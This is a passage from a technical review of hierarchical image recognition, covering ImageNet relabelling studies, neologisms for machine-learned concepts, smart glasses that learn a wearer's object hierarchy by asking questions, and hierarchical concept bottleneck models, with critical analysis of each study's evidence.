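| AlexNet | 54.3 | 59.6 | 51.0 | 59.4 | 58.7 |
| ZFNet | 61.2 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| VGG | 65.5 | 74.3 | 69.9 | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 73.4 | 83.5 | 72.7 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| ResNet | 59.3 | 73.2 | 53.8 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| DenseNet | 72.4 | 79.3 | 69.2 | 74.1 | 76.9 |
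| Residual Attention Network | 71.3 | 78.4 | 70.6 | 74.8 | 75.5 |
| SENet | 72.8 | 81.1 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 79.0 |

The 2026 paper reports gains of 4.5 to 13.9 percentage points, which it describes as results from an earlier evaluation on birds, vehicles and musical instruments. But all 16 values are identical to those in the group's 2023 paper on high-quality annotation, which used only musical instruments. They almost certainly come from the same experiment. If so, they are not evidence about birds or vehicles.

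A more serious problem is that the two sets of networks seem to differ in their test pictures and labels as well as their training data. The 2023 paper compares 3,660 original ImageNet pictures with 4,605 cropped and relabelled ones, and uses 80% of each collection for training and 20% for testing.

This could produce a gain without any improvement in the networks. Suppose a network identifies 80% of instruments correctly, and 10% of the test labels are wrong. If the network never happens to repeat a wrong label, it scores 72%. Correcting the test labels raises its score to 80%, although the network is exactly the same. Volkov's group observed a real effect of this kind when it scored existing models against its new ImageNet labels. GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6% without any retraining, while EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, hardly changed. (Part of the rise may be due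 to the more lenient scoring, which accepts any correct label when a picture has several.)

Relabelling may also have made some answers easier to guess. In a sample of 450 pictures, 50 from each original class, an expert using the new method labelled 123 as "stringed instrument". A program that always answered "stringed instrument" would score 11% on the original labels and 27% on the expert's.

The 2023 paper measures the effects of cropping and relabelling separately. For ResNet, cropping alone raised accuracy from 59.3% to 61.0%, and relabelling alone raised it to 72.9%. Relabelling therefore accounts for most of the gain. But the new labels presumably applied to the test pictures too, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they improved the training or made the test easier.

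The 2022 study is more informative because it used the same 1,438 pictures throughout and included new labels by name. On average, relabelling the pictures by name raised the score 6.9 points above the score with ImageNet's labels, and using differentiae added only another 1.1. Each of the 143 test pictures is worth 0.7 points, so using differentiae instead of names meant between one fewer and four more correctly classified pictures, depending on the network. Most of the benefit seems to have come from relabelling the pictures, whichever method the annotators used.

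*Incremental Image Labeling via Iterative Refinement* reports gains of 6.3 to 20.3 points for five of the networks on "the same test set". These gains would be better evidence if the test labels were the same as well as the pictures. Even then, labels that followed the new definitions would favour the networks trained on those definitions, because they would have learned when to answer "guitar" and when to answer "acoustic guitar". A fair test would use a separate set of pictures labelled by experts and accept any answer that was true of the picture, however general.

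### Inventing new words

Relabelling assumes that people already have the right concepts and that the machine should learn them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that this can work in general. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, with some concepts belonging only to people and others only to machines. They expect even concepts that seem shared to differ on close inspection.

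One of their examples is the Go program AlphaGo, which surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. It may have recognised a general pattern on the board that people had no concept of. Researchers have extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, so people can learn at least some concepts of this kind.

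Hewitt's group proposes neologisms, or new words, for such concepts. A good neologism would be general enough to reuse, yet specific enough to be informative. It would also guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt's group would write sentiment_M instead, with M for machine, as a reminder that the network's concept probably differs from the human one.

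The same naming habit would suit image recognisers. If ImageNet's training pictures have the same fault as its validation pictures, a network trained on them has a class called "goldfinch" that mostly means American goldfinch. Calling the class goldfinch_M would at least warn the user about the mismatch.

Hewitt's group also tried teaching new words to language models. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2026), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, extended the method. They add one word to the model's vocabulary and adjust only its embedding e, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In its simplest form, training looks for the e that minimises

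Σ −log p(y | x, e)

where each x is a request containing the new word and each y is a response that shows the intended concept. The two papers used new words to control the length and variety of responses, as well as flattery and wrong answers. All of these demonstrations concern language models. CLIP also represents words as embeddings, so someone could try a similar method on pictures, but the results so far are not evidence that it would help an image recogniser.

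A recogniser that explains its classes in ordinary words may still use those words in ways its users would not expect. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* trained a new word on one-sentence answers and asked Gemma, a small Google model, for synonyms. Gemma suggested "lack", which seemed wrong until a request for a tiramisu recipe as "a lack answer" produced only a handful of clipped words. In that setting, the model treated "lack" as an instruction to be brief, a meaning English speakers would not guess. The researchers do not yet know when to expect this.

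### New labels or new words?

The Trento group could reply that many mismatches come from people's labels, not from alien concepts. A new word will not fix a class full of mislabeled pet ferrets. People can also communicate about things they have no word for. Bengali has no word for the koto, but a speaker can describe one as a board zither with thirteen strings and movable bridges. A user can check that description immediately, whereas a new word is useless until the user has learned it.

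Hewitt's group anticipates part of this objection. They agree that a long description may be possible for any concept, but point out that short words are easier to use and combine, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This argument works well for researchers who discuss the same feature of a network every day, but less well for someone who wants to know just once why a program called something a koto.

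Their stronger reply is that correct labels do not determine which concept a network learns. A network trained on perfectly labelled kotos could still recognise them by the players' kimonos. The 2023 Trento paper offers heat maps as evidence that its networks attend to the right features, such as the keyboard of a keyboard instrument. But people who expect a highlighted keyboard may be too easily satisfied by one, and a highlighted region does not show which of its properties the network used. A related danger is concept leakage, in which a score for "six strings" also carries other information.

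Designers could combine the two remedies by relabeling the pictures, training the network, and then testing whether its answer changes when the number of strings changes. If it does, "thirteen strings" is a reasonable name for what the network has learned; otherwise, the name should at least have an M after it.

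## How can a recogniser learn one user's hierarchy by asking questions?

Smart glasses only have to match how their wearer organises objects, and they can ask the wearer questions, whereas the labels of a large dataset have to suit everyone who uses it. In *Towards Visual Semantics*, Giunchiglia, Erculiani and Passerini (2021) imagine glasses that start with no classes and gradually learn to organise objects as their wearer does. The glasses ask whether an object is the same general kind of thing as one they have already stored and whether anything sets the two apart, but not what the object is called.

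### Recognition and classification

The design borrows from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose paper *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (1998) argues that our most basic concepts are abilities to recognise something again. Millikan calls the things we recognise "substances". Something is a substance if you can learn things from one encounter with it that will probably still be true at the next, for a reason and not by luck. Cats are a substance, because someone who sees one cat eat fish has learned something useful about other cats. Milk and a particular person are also substances. "The red square" is not, because seeing one red square teaches you nothing about the next except that it is red and square.

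No single encounter shows everything about a substance. For example, the pattern on the front of a quilt can't be seen from the back. So people collect many ways of recognising the same thing, such as a relative's voice, footsteps and handwriting. Any of these can fail, and none defines the relative. At three, Millikan's mother insisted that her father was "Uncle Albert" because he had come home without his beard.

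The Trento group calls such abilities substance concepts. It contrasts them with classification concepts, which group things under a word according to the properties in its definition. According to Giunchiglia and Fumagalli's *Concepts as (Recognition) Abilities* (2016), a substance concept needs no name and changes as new views of the thing come in. The group plans to build a hierarchy of substance concepts from video and use the wearer's answers to align it with the wearer's classification concepts. In *Aligning Visual and Lexical Semantics*, Giunchiglia and colleagues add the words only after building this hierarchy.

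In *Unicepts*, Millikan (2025) holds that names of kinds have no definitions unless somebody has stipulated them. Instead, each person has a private store of information about the kind, a "unicept". Private unicepts suit glasses that serve one wearer, but the lack of definitions is hard to reconcile with this plan's use of genus and differentia.

There is also disagreement about whether a user's categories can be wrong. Millikan thinks they can, because facts about the world determine what a cat is. On her view, a two-year-old who calls a lion "kitty" is still learning to recognise cats. Glasses that learned from the same child would group the lion with the cats, which is right for understanding the child but wrong if the child wants to find out about lions.

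### From video to genus and differentia

An encounter is one occasion on which the user sees an object, recorded as a short video. A network turns each frame into an embedding, and the program averages the embeddings of neighbouring frames that look alike. The Trento group calls the result a visual object, although "view" would be clearer. In the 2021 program, each view covers 50 frames and a new one starts every 15 frames, which at 60 frames a second means just under a second of video and a new view every quarter of a second.

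An object, finally, is the set of all views from all the encounters that belong together. It can be a particular wallet or wallets in general, since the program represents both in the same way. (This follows Millikan, and it is disputed as psychology. *Different structures for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (1998), a commentary on Millikan's article, argues that even infants distinguish a kind, such as mice, from an individual, such as Mama.)

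The network was trained without class labels so that its embeddings would not already favour somebody else's categories. The group had run into this problem in *Continual egocentric object recognition* (Erculiani, Giunchiglia and Passerini, 2019), which used a network trained on ImageNet, where all coffee mugs belong to one class. Such training tends to make a network ignore the differences between mugs, and the program was worse at distinguishing nine mugs than objects of various kinds.

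Two views match if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold θ. The distance between two objects A and B is the smallest distance between any view v of A and any view w of B:

d(A, B) = min d(v, w)

In the 2021 program, two objects have the same genus if d(A, B) < θ, so a single matching pair of views is enough. The program then sets aside the views that belong to the genus and compares the rest. If none of the remaining views match, the objects are different and those views are their differentia.

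Giunchiglia and colleagues tested this on objects including two wallets that differed only in the card inside. The wallets share a genus because they look the same when closed, and the different cards they show when open are the differentia.

When the user says that two objects share a genus but are different, the program counts every view that matches across the two as part of the genus, including coincidental matches. If two friends both wore red sweaters when the glasses first recorded them, the sweater would become part of what makes them people. The theory allows a system to leave out such matches, but the program's formula includes them all. The program also treats a missing match as a difference, even if the match is missing only because nobody opened the wallet in front of the camera.

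### Searching the tree

The 2021 program handled only trees of two levels. Erculiani and colleagues extended the method to any depth in 2023. For each new encounter, their program works as follows:

1. It converts the video into views.
2. For each view, it starts at the root of the tree, which stands for "thing", and computes the probability that the view belongs to each child. If the most probable child exceeds a rejection threshold, the program moves there and repeats the step. Otherwise it stops where it is.
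3. It compares the nodes that the different views have reached and proposes the one with the highest probability. It ignores views that never left the root, unless all of them stayed there.
4. It asks the user whether the proposed node is a genus of the new object. After each "no" it moves up to the parent and asks again.
5. From the node the user accepts, it works downwards again by asking about genus and differentia, until the new object has a place in the tree.

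Step 2 resembles the hierarchical classifier that chose between stringed and wind instruments, but it can stop early. Step 3 is cautious. It chooses a view that stops at "stringed instrument" with a probability of 0.9 over one that reaches "guitar" with 0.7, even though "guitar" may be right and would save the user some questions.

Because of the last two steps, a bad proposal from the program wastes the user's time but does not put the object in the wrong place in the tree. The 2021 program had weaker safeguards. It asked only about the single most similar object in memory, so after a "no" it created a new object, even when the right one was already there. When no user was available, it acted on its own predictions, and in one run it filed a wallet as a smartphone.

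### The Extreme Value Machine

The probabilities in step 2 come from the Extreme Value Machine (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015). An ordinary classifier divides all its probability among the classes it was trained on, so one trained only on guitars, kotos and flutes has to label a teapot as one of the three. The Extreme Value Machine can label the teapot "unknown" instead. It gives each stored example its own region, whose size depends on how close the examples of other classes are.

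To find that size, the method takes the distances from a stored example to the nearest examples of other classes and halves them, because a boundary between two examples would run about halfway between them. A theorem about extreme values, which does for minima and maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages, implies that the smallest of these half-distances follow a Weibull distribution. The probability that a new example at distance d still belongs with the stored one is then

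p = exp(−(d / b)^k)

where b sets the width of the region and k sets how sharply the probability falls at its edge. The method fits both numbers separately for each stored example. The probability for a class is the highest value that any of its examples gives.

Suppose a stored view of a guitar has b = 4 and k = 2. A new view at distance 2 gets a probability of exp(−0.25), or about 0.78. At distance 4 it gets 0.37, and at distance 8 it gets 0.02. If the system then learns about kotos, which look more like guitars than drums do, the nearest examples of another class are closer, and a new fit might give b = 2. The probability at distance 2 then drops from 0.78 to 0.37. The system has become stricter about what counts as a guitar, much as people need finer distinctions when similar things are around.

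Rudd and colleagues keep only non-redundant examples, which they call extreme vectors. On ImageNet these were between 25% and 29% of the total. Erculiani and colleagues keep every view and count the views of all the nodes below a node as examples of that node.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker for smart glasses than for ImageNet, because it assumes many examples from other classes and a new pair of glasses has none. Rudd and colleagues fitted each distribution to about 34,000 half-distances in their ImageNet test, while the 2023 Trento experiment had 405 videos in total. *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (Vignotto and Engelke, 2018) also showed that the method can fail on fairly simple tasks when known and unknown classes are spread out differently in the embedding space. So it is safer to treat p as a useful score than as a calibrated probability.

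### Learning when to stop and when to ask

The rejection threshold comes from the user's past answers. The program chooses the value that would have got the most of them right, where "right" means that p was above the threshold when the user said yes and below it when the user said no. Suppose the user has answered five questions:

| Probability the program computed | User's answer |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | yes |
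| 0.75 | yes |
| 0.55 | no |
| 0.30 | no |
| 0.20 | yes |

A threshold of 0.65 gets four of the five right, and no threshold gets all five. The program only has to try one value in each gap between neighbouring probabilities, so the search takes almost no time.

The same threshold applies throughout the tree. In 2021 the group had suggested a separate threshold for each genus, which would make sense, since drums may vary more than guitars do. The Extreme Value Machine already accounts partly for such differences, because b differs from one stored view to the next.

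The 2023 program asks about every encounter, which would soon become tiresome. The 2019 program asked more selectively, using two distance thresholds. It treated an object as familiar if its distance was below the lower threshold and as new if it was above the upper one, and asked only about cases in between. It placed this middle band where the user's past answers had been most mixed, and made it wide enough to contain a fixed share of those answers.

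The number of questions this saved depended on the order of the videos. The test used 100 household and office objects, each filmed five times on different backgrounds. With the videos in random order, the band had to contain 92% of past answers for the program to do about as well as a version that always asked. When new objects arrived gradually, in about 30% of encounters, a band containing 35% of past answers was enough, and the program asked about fewer than 30% of the videos. Everyday life is probably closer to the gradual order, because people see their own mug many times before they see the next unfamiliar object.

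### A koto, a musician and a novice

Suppose the glasses have so far seen a few guitars and a few drums. Their tree has a root with two unnamed nodes below it, one for each group. Nothing yet determines whether the node that holds the guitars means "guitar" or "stringed instrument".

The wearer now looks at a koto, and the video yields three views. A close view of the strings scores 0.70 for the guitar node and 0.05 for the drum node. A view of the whole body scores 0.40 and 0.10, and a view of the underside scores 0.20 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.65, only the view of the strings scores high enough to move below the root, so the glasses propose the guitar node.

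A musician says that a koto is not a kind of guitar. The glasses then move up to the root, "thing", which the musician has to accept because a koto is a thing. The musician's answers to further questions show that the koto shares something with the guitars that the drums lack, but also differs from the guitars. The glasses therefore add a new node above the koto and the guitars.

A novice accepts the proposal. To this wearer, the koto and the guitars are all stringed instruments, and nothing that matters sets the koto apart. The glasses add the koto's views to the existing node. Once the two wearers have named their nodes, the trees look like this:

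| Level | Musician's tree | Novice's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Top | thing | thing |
| Middle | stringed instrument; drum | stringed instrument (the guitars and the koto); drum |
| Bottom | guitar; koto | (nothing) |

The trees differ but are consistent, because merging the musician's guitar and koto categories produces the novice's tree. When a second koto appears, the musician's glasses can correctly propose "koto" and the novice's "stringed instrument".

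A more observant novice might say that the koto differs from the guitars without knowing its name. The tree would then have the same shape as the musician's, with an unnamed node in place of "koto". The main advantage of not asking for names is that the recogniser can learn distinctions the user can't name. The annotators in the Trento instrument study often didn't know the names either.

Expertise can change a tree much more than this. In *Object Recognition as Classification via Visual Properties*, Giunchiglia and Bagchi (2021) imagine a florist wearing smart glasses in a nursery full of daisies. The florist would want a node for each species. Giunchiglia and Bagchi suggest that most other people would put all the daisies in one node, or at most separate the purple ones.

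### What the experiments measured

The 2021 experiment used five types of object: a coffee pod, a multiplug, a pencil case, a smartphone and a wallet. The two objects of each type looked identical except from one side or in one state. The group filmed every object ten times against a blank background, and half of the videos showed the distinguishing view. They ran the program 2,000 times with the videos in different orders. In each run, the user gave feedback on the first five videos, and on each later one with a probability of 100%, 30%, 20% or 10%.

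All four versions ended up about equally accurate on the genus, though those with less feedback did better in the first half of the experiment. Giunchiglia and colleagues explain that most early videos show new objects, so a program that gets an answer every time learns to expect new ones. Feedback was more useful for the differentia, where the version with 10% feedback remained much less accurate than the one with full feedback. The differentia figures cover only videos for which the program had already found the right genus, so they overstate its overall ability to identify an object.

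Erculiani and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2023, with 81 objects arranged in a tree. The tree had four levels below the root, and every node above the bottom level had three children. They filmed each object five times against a uniform background, which gave 405 encounters, and ran the program with 100 random orderings. They measured error as the number of edges in the tree between the node the program proposed and the correct one. For example, proposing "guitar" for a koto would be two edges out, one up to "stringed instrument" and one down to "koto".

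They compared the program with a baseline that always proposed the root. The program's average distance rose at first, as the tree grew quickly, and began to fall after about 60 encounters. The baseline's average distance kept rising towards four edges, the distance from the root to any object at the bottom of the tree. The program was clearly better, and its lead grew as it saw more objects.

This baseline is easy to beat because it never learns. In a complete tree of this shape, two different objects are about 7.1 edges apart on average. A program that ignored the hierarchy and proposed the most similar stored object would therefore beat the baseline if it was right more than 44% of the time, even if its mistakes were random. Without a comparison with such a program, the experiment can't show that searching from general to specific helped.

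The number of edges is also only a rough guide to the user's effort. Moving up one level takes a single "no", but moving down may take several questions if a node has three children.

The user in the 2023 experiment was also a program, which looked up each answer in the true tree and so never hesitated or misunderstood a question. Real users would do both, and they would sometimes contradict themselves, like the students who changed their minds about what counts as furniture. The 2021 paper lists noisy feedback, varied backgrounds and partly hidden objects as problems for later work. *3rd Continual Learning Workshop Challenge on Egocentric Category and Instance Level Object Understanding* (Pellegrini, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset that would be a much harder test, with more than 1,000 main objects from over 250 categories in about 100,000 video frames.

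### Does the program recognise a genus?

A shared view works well as a genus for two wallets, but less well for broader kinds. A guitar and a koto look alike in a close view of the strings but in hardly any other, and a guitar and a drum may have no matching view. Giunchiglia and Fumagalli recognised this problem in 2016 and thought it best to treat "animal" as a collection of cats, dogs and so on, without trying to recognise animals in general from sensory input. This agrees with Rosch's finding that members of general categories have few attributes in common.

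The 2023 program follows that advice in a way. It counts an object as a stringed instrument if one of the object's views is close to a stored view of any stringed instrument, so it needs no feature that all stringed instruments share. But the same stored view can therefore decide every step. If the koto's strings look like those of one guitar, that guitar may be the reason for choosing "musical instrument", then "stringed instrument" and then "guitar". The program works through the categories in the human order without using a separate reason for each, unlike a person who first looks for taut strings and then counts them.

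The differentia has a related weakness. It is a set of views and does not identify which property of those views matters. The glasses could show a musician the views that distinguish the koto from the guitars, but a koto's strings differ from a guitar's in number, spacing and the wood behind them. In the experiments, the differences were features such as a card or a piece of tape, which a person could have spotted at once, but the group did not show the views to anyone as an explanation.

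Leaving out the user would make these problems worse, because nobody could correct a misleading resemblance. *Building a Visual Semantics Aware Object Hierarchy* (Diao, 2022) nevertheless proposes building the hierarchy from visual information alone and then comparing it with WordNet's. The paper reports a preliminary relative improvement of about 10% in recognition, but this comes from training networks on the relabelled musical instruments of the 2022 study, so it is not evidence that the unsupervised hierarchy works.

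In all of these programs, the user's answers change the tree and the thresholds but not the embedding network. If the network gives nearly the same embedding to a six-stringed instrument and a thirteen-stringed one, the glasses can store the musician's distinction but cannot apply it to the next koto.

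## How can a network be built to separate general from specific features?

A network is more likely to detect how many strings an instrument has if it has a separate output for "six strings" and someone trains that output on labelled pictures. A concept bottleneck model predicts the class using only named outputs like this one. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its standard form. A network g scores the picture x on concepts that people have named, and a simpler function f turns those scores into a class, so the answer is f(g(x)). In the paper's test on the bird photographs of CUB, g scored 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and f was a single layer of weights that picked one of 200 species.

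Koh's group compared three ways of training the two parts. They trained f on the true attributes and g separately, or g first and then f on g's scores, or both together to minimise

species loss + λ × attribute loss

where λ sets how much the attributes matter. The version trained together got 19.9% of the test birds wrong, and the other two about 24%. An ordinary network that ignored the attributes got 17.5% wrong, so naming the features cost between 2 and 7 percentage points.

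Accuracy on CUB is a poor guide to whether a network uses the features it names. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers only on the attributes that annotators recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while concept bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because a photograph can show gradations that a yes-or-no attribute misses. But Koh's group used majority votes to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network can also get the attributes right by recognising the species first and then predicting the attributes assigned to it. Differences of one or two percentage points in accuracy on CUB therefore mean little.

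### One list for two jobs

A chickadee has features that make it a bird, such as feathers, and features that set it apart from other birds, such as a black cap. A flat bottleneck puts them all in one list. If f is a single layer, the score of each class is

score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + ...

with one weight w for each concept score c. Suppose a tiny model has three classes. The weights for "chickadee" are 2 for feathers and 3 for a black cap, those for "cardinal" are 2 for feathers and 3 for a red crest, and "guitar" has a weight of 4 for strings. A picture that scores 1 for feathers and 1 for a black cap gives totals of 5, 2 and 0, which correspond to a 95% probability of a chickadee.

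An explanation drawn from this model would read "black cap 3, feathers 2". Feathers add the same amount to both birds' scores, so they only help to rule out the guitar, while the black cap also rules out the cardinal. The explanation includes both the genus and the differentia, but the user can't tell from the numbers which is which.

The black cap doesn't depend on the feathers in the model either. If the user sets feathers to 0, the probability of a chickadee only falls to 91%, so the model now predicts a chickadee without feathers. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) point out the same problem in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*: a flat list can have "Dog" switched on and "Animal" switched off.

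Xie and colleagues describe two earlier explainable networks with multiple levels. In 2019, Peter Hase and colleagues built a network that learns visual prototypes for the classes at each level of a hierarchy and classifies a picture by comparing it with them. It can show a user which prototype the picture resembles, but it doesn't name the features they share. The coarse-to-fine bottleneck, which Konstantinos Panousis and colleagues published in 2024, names features and looks for some in the whole image and others in small patches. But a small patch can show something as general as feathers, and both levels are used to predict classes from the same flat list.

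### Two lists and two classifiers

Xie's own network, HIL-CBM, has two lists of concepts and two lists of classes. It extends the label-free bottleneck of Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), which did without human annotators. In that design, a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP measures how well each one fits each picture. HIL-CBM does this at two levels:

1. GPT-4 groups the classes into more general ones. ImageNet's 1,000 classes become 61 groups such as "dog", and CUB's 200 species become 70.
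2. GPT-4 lists features for the classes at each level.
3. Two concept layers read the same image features from a pretrained network. One scores the general concepts and the other the specific ones.
4. Two classifiers, one on each concept layer, choose a general class and a specific class.

Training starts with the concept layers. Each concept has its own unit, which should respond to the same pictures that CLIP matches with the concept's name:

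L_concept = −Σ sim(q_i, P_i)

Here q_i lists how strongly unit i responds to each training picture, and P_i lists CLIP's similarity between the concept's text and the same pictures. Sim is the cosine similarity of the cubed values, which gives the most weight to the pictures that fit best. The sum covers both layers.

Another term makes the two layers look at the same part of the picture. For each layer, a technique called Grad-CAM produces a heat map M of the regions that most affect its outputs, and the loss is the squared difference between the maps:

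L_visual = ‖M_general − M_specific‖²

The classifiers come next. Each learns from the usual penalty for wrong answers plus an "elastic net" penalty on its weights,

R(W) = ½(1 − α) Σ w² + α Σ |w|

which sets most of the weights to exactly zero, so that each class depends on only a few concepts.

In the last stage, the two classifiers train together with a tree-path loss. The scores of all the general and all the specific classes go into one softmax, where they compete for a single total of 1. If q is a class's share of that total, the loss works out as

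L_path = −ln q(true general class) − ln q(true specific class)

and is smallest when each of the two true classes gets half. The full loss for this stage is the ordinary penalty for each classifier plus λ × L_path. Xie's group got the best results with a weight of 0.1 on the tree-path loss and 0.7 on the visual loss.

Both loss terms enforce less than they are meant to. The visual loss compares one combined map per layer, so it is just as low when both maps highlight the branch as when both highlight the bird. The tree-path loss depends only on the shares of the two correct classes. If the network assigns a picture of a golden retriever 0.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for "golden retriever", the loss is 2.12 whether the remaining 0.3 goes to another breed of dog or to "cat". The loss does favor correct answers at both levels, which are always consistent, but it penalizes a contradictory pair of wrong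 answers no more than a consistent pair.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly. CIFAR-100 contains small pictures of everyday things, and Places365 contains indoor and outdoor scenes. The two-headed network has a general classifier and a specific classifier but no named concepts.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
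|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific classes: flat label-free model | 65.13 | 74.31 | 43.68 | 71.95 |
| Specific classes: the same with more concepts | – | 74.39 | – | 72.09 |
| Specific classes: flat model that also locates concepts | – | 74.35 | 46.73 | 75.32 |
| Specific classes: two-headed network | 58.60 | 75.92 | 40.42 | 74.36 |
| Specific classes: HIL-CBM | 69.50 | 75.35 | 47.59 | 75.54 |
| General classes: two-headed network | 72.39 | 83.78 | 62.66 | 82.46 |
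| General classes: HIL-CBM | 73.55 | 83.08 | 57.91 | 81.50 |

On ImageNet, HIL-CBM is 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the flat label-free model. HIL-CBM also has more concepts, so Xie's group gave the flat model as many as HIL-CBM's two layers have together. The flat model's accuracy rose only from 71.95% to 72.09%. The group concludes that the gain comes from the hierarchy itself.

The control rules out the number of concepts as the cause of the higher accuracy, but the hierarchy is not the only remaining explanation. When Xie's group trained the two-layer network without the visual loss or the joint last stage, it reached 72.03% on ImageNet, about the same as the enlarged flat model. A second layer alone therefore adds almost nothing. Adding only the visual loss raised accuracy to 72.74%, and adding only the joint stage raised it to 74.90%.

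Most of the gain therefore comes from the joint stage, which also retrains the weights kept by the elastic net, without its penalty. That penalty shrinks useful weights along with useless ones, so retraining without it could well help a flat model, which has no hierarchy. The study does not include a flat model retrained this way.

A flat model can nearly match HIL-CBM by a different method. Benou and Raviv's 2025 model, the flat one in the table that also locates its concepts in the image, scores 0.2 points lower on ImageNet.

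### Two answers to one picture

HIL-CBM's two classifiers can contradict each other, for example by predicting "cat" and "golden retriever" for the same image. Their predictions are incompatible for about 16% of ImageNet images and about 10% of CUB images. This happens because the two branches run in parallel from the same image features, so the specific classifier never receives the general prediction. Xie's group wants explanations that start from "bird" and then give a soft grey back as the reason for "chickadee", but the network predicts "chickadee" without using the "bird" prediction.

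The network's specific classifier is a better guide to an image's general class than its general classifier. On ImageNet, the general classifier is right for 81.50% of images, while the specific classifier's answer belongs to the right general class for 87.77%. The gap is smaller on CUB, at 83.08% against 84.32%. Rosch's group suspected that people similarly recognize a guitar first and then infer that it is a musical instrument.

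These figures also limit HIL-CBM's hierarchical consistent accuracy, which is how often it is right at both levels at once. On ImageNet this can't exceed 75.54%, the accuracy of the specific classifier. It would be lowest, at about 65%, if as many of the contradictions as possible fell on images where the specific answer is right and the general one wrong.

Deciding the general class through named concepts also seems to make classification at that level worse. The plain two-headed network does better at the general level on three of the four datasets (all but CIFAR-100), by almost 5 points on Places365.

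The concepts are another weak point. Xie's group asked GPT-4 for the most important features for recognising each class and for the things most often seen around it. They did not ask what sets the class apart from its siblings, and the things most often seen around an electric guitar may well include a stage. For the specific layer, they reused the flat model's concepts to keep the comparison fair. So HIL-CBM adds a general list beside the mixed list of feathers and black caps, rather than sorting the mixed list into two.

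### A tree with its own features at each branch

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, come closer to working from the general to the specific. They cluster CLIP embeddings into a tree, much as Schwalbe's group did, and ask a language model to name the groups. Each branching point, or node, has its own short list of concepts and uses only those to choose among its children:

p(child | node) = softmax(concept scores × weights / T)

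where T is a learned number that controls how decisive the node is. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, times a learned correction for that class.

The path shows a user where their model was unsure. For example, the model mislabelled a picture of a parking meter as "reel". It assigned a probability of nearly 100% to "Objects & Structures", then 69% to "Everyday Objects & Apparel" and 31% to "Structures & Vehicles", and then 99% to "reel". The probabilities along the chosen path multiply to about 69%, with nearly all the uncertainty at the second step.

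Wang and Paschke's prompts are also close to a request for a genus and a differentia. For each class, the prompt gives the language model the parent classes and the siblings, and asks for some traits that fit the parent and some that distinguish the class from its siblings. Wang and Paschke used the resulting concepts only for their example explanations. The accuracy tests used lists from an earlier flat model, so they don't show whether asking about siblings helps.

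On ImageNet, the tree reached 72.88% accuracy, compared with 73.03% for a plain linear classifier on the same CLIP embeddings. It used about 339 concepts per class, while flat models with the same total number of concepts used about 860. Still, 339 is far more features than a person would use to define an object such as a guitar. The tree was also very shallow, with only five branching nodes for 1,000 classes, or about 200 options per node, so it must have separated most classes by choosing among many at once.

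The model doesn't choose a genus first either, because it picks the class with the highest product. If the probabilities for the blurred photograph are 0.35 for guitar, 0.25 for koto and 0.40 for flute, then, leaving aside the correction for each class, it would answer "flute", as a flat classifier would, although a stringed instrument is more likely, at 0.60.

The concepts at general nodes can fit an image poorly. For a photograph of a weightlifter, the top concepts at the first step included "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool", the latter perhaps because the lift is called the "clean and jerk". At the last step, the model correctly identified "weight plates visible on barbell". Rosch's results would roughly predict this, since members of a general category share few visible features.

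### Splitting a broad feature into narrower ones

The designs so far arrange classes in a hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) instead arranges the features in a hierarchy and leaves the final classes flat. Its network, HiCEM, might use the broad concept "contains fruit" and its sub-concept "contains apples" to decide which recipe a kitchen is ready for.

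HiCEM builds on an earlier design called a concept embedding model. An ordinary bottleneck passes on one number per concept, which is often too little to identify the class. A concept embedding model passes on a list of numbers, which it mixes from two embeddings, c⁺ for when the concept is present and c⁻ for when it is absent:

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

where p is the probability that the concept is present. The extra room makes the model more accurate but less transparent, since Saralajew and colleagues found that its answers could not be reconstructed from the probabilities alone.

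Hill's group noticed that these embeddings contain finer distinctions than anyone had labelled. The embedding for "contains vegetables" may differ between onions and carrots, for example. They recover the distinctions with a method called Concept Splitting:

1. They train a concept embedding model on broad concepts only and store the embedding of each concept for every training picture.
2. They separate the embeddings for pictures where the model found the concept present from those where it found the concept absent.
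3. They train a sparse autoencoder on each set. This is a network that has to rebuild its input from a long list of features while using only a few of them at a time, which encourages each feature to stand for something distinct.
4. They treat each feature as a possible sub-concept, and label every picture that activates it as having that sub-concept.
5. They train HiCEM on the broad labels and the new, narrower ones.

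A person can work out what a sub-concept means by looking at the pictures that activate it most. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, the only broad concepts were whether each digit was greater than three, and one sub-concept turned out to mean "the top digit is 6".

HiCEM computes the probability of a broad concept from its sub-concepts. Let p⁺ be the probability of the likeliest sub-concept that occurs only when the broad concept is present, and p⁻ that of the likeliest one that occurs only when it is absent. Then

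p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

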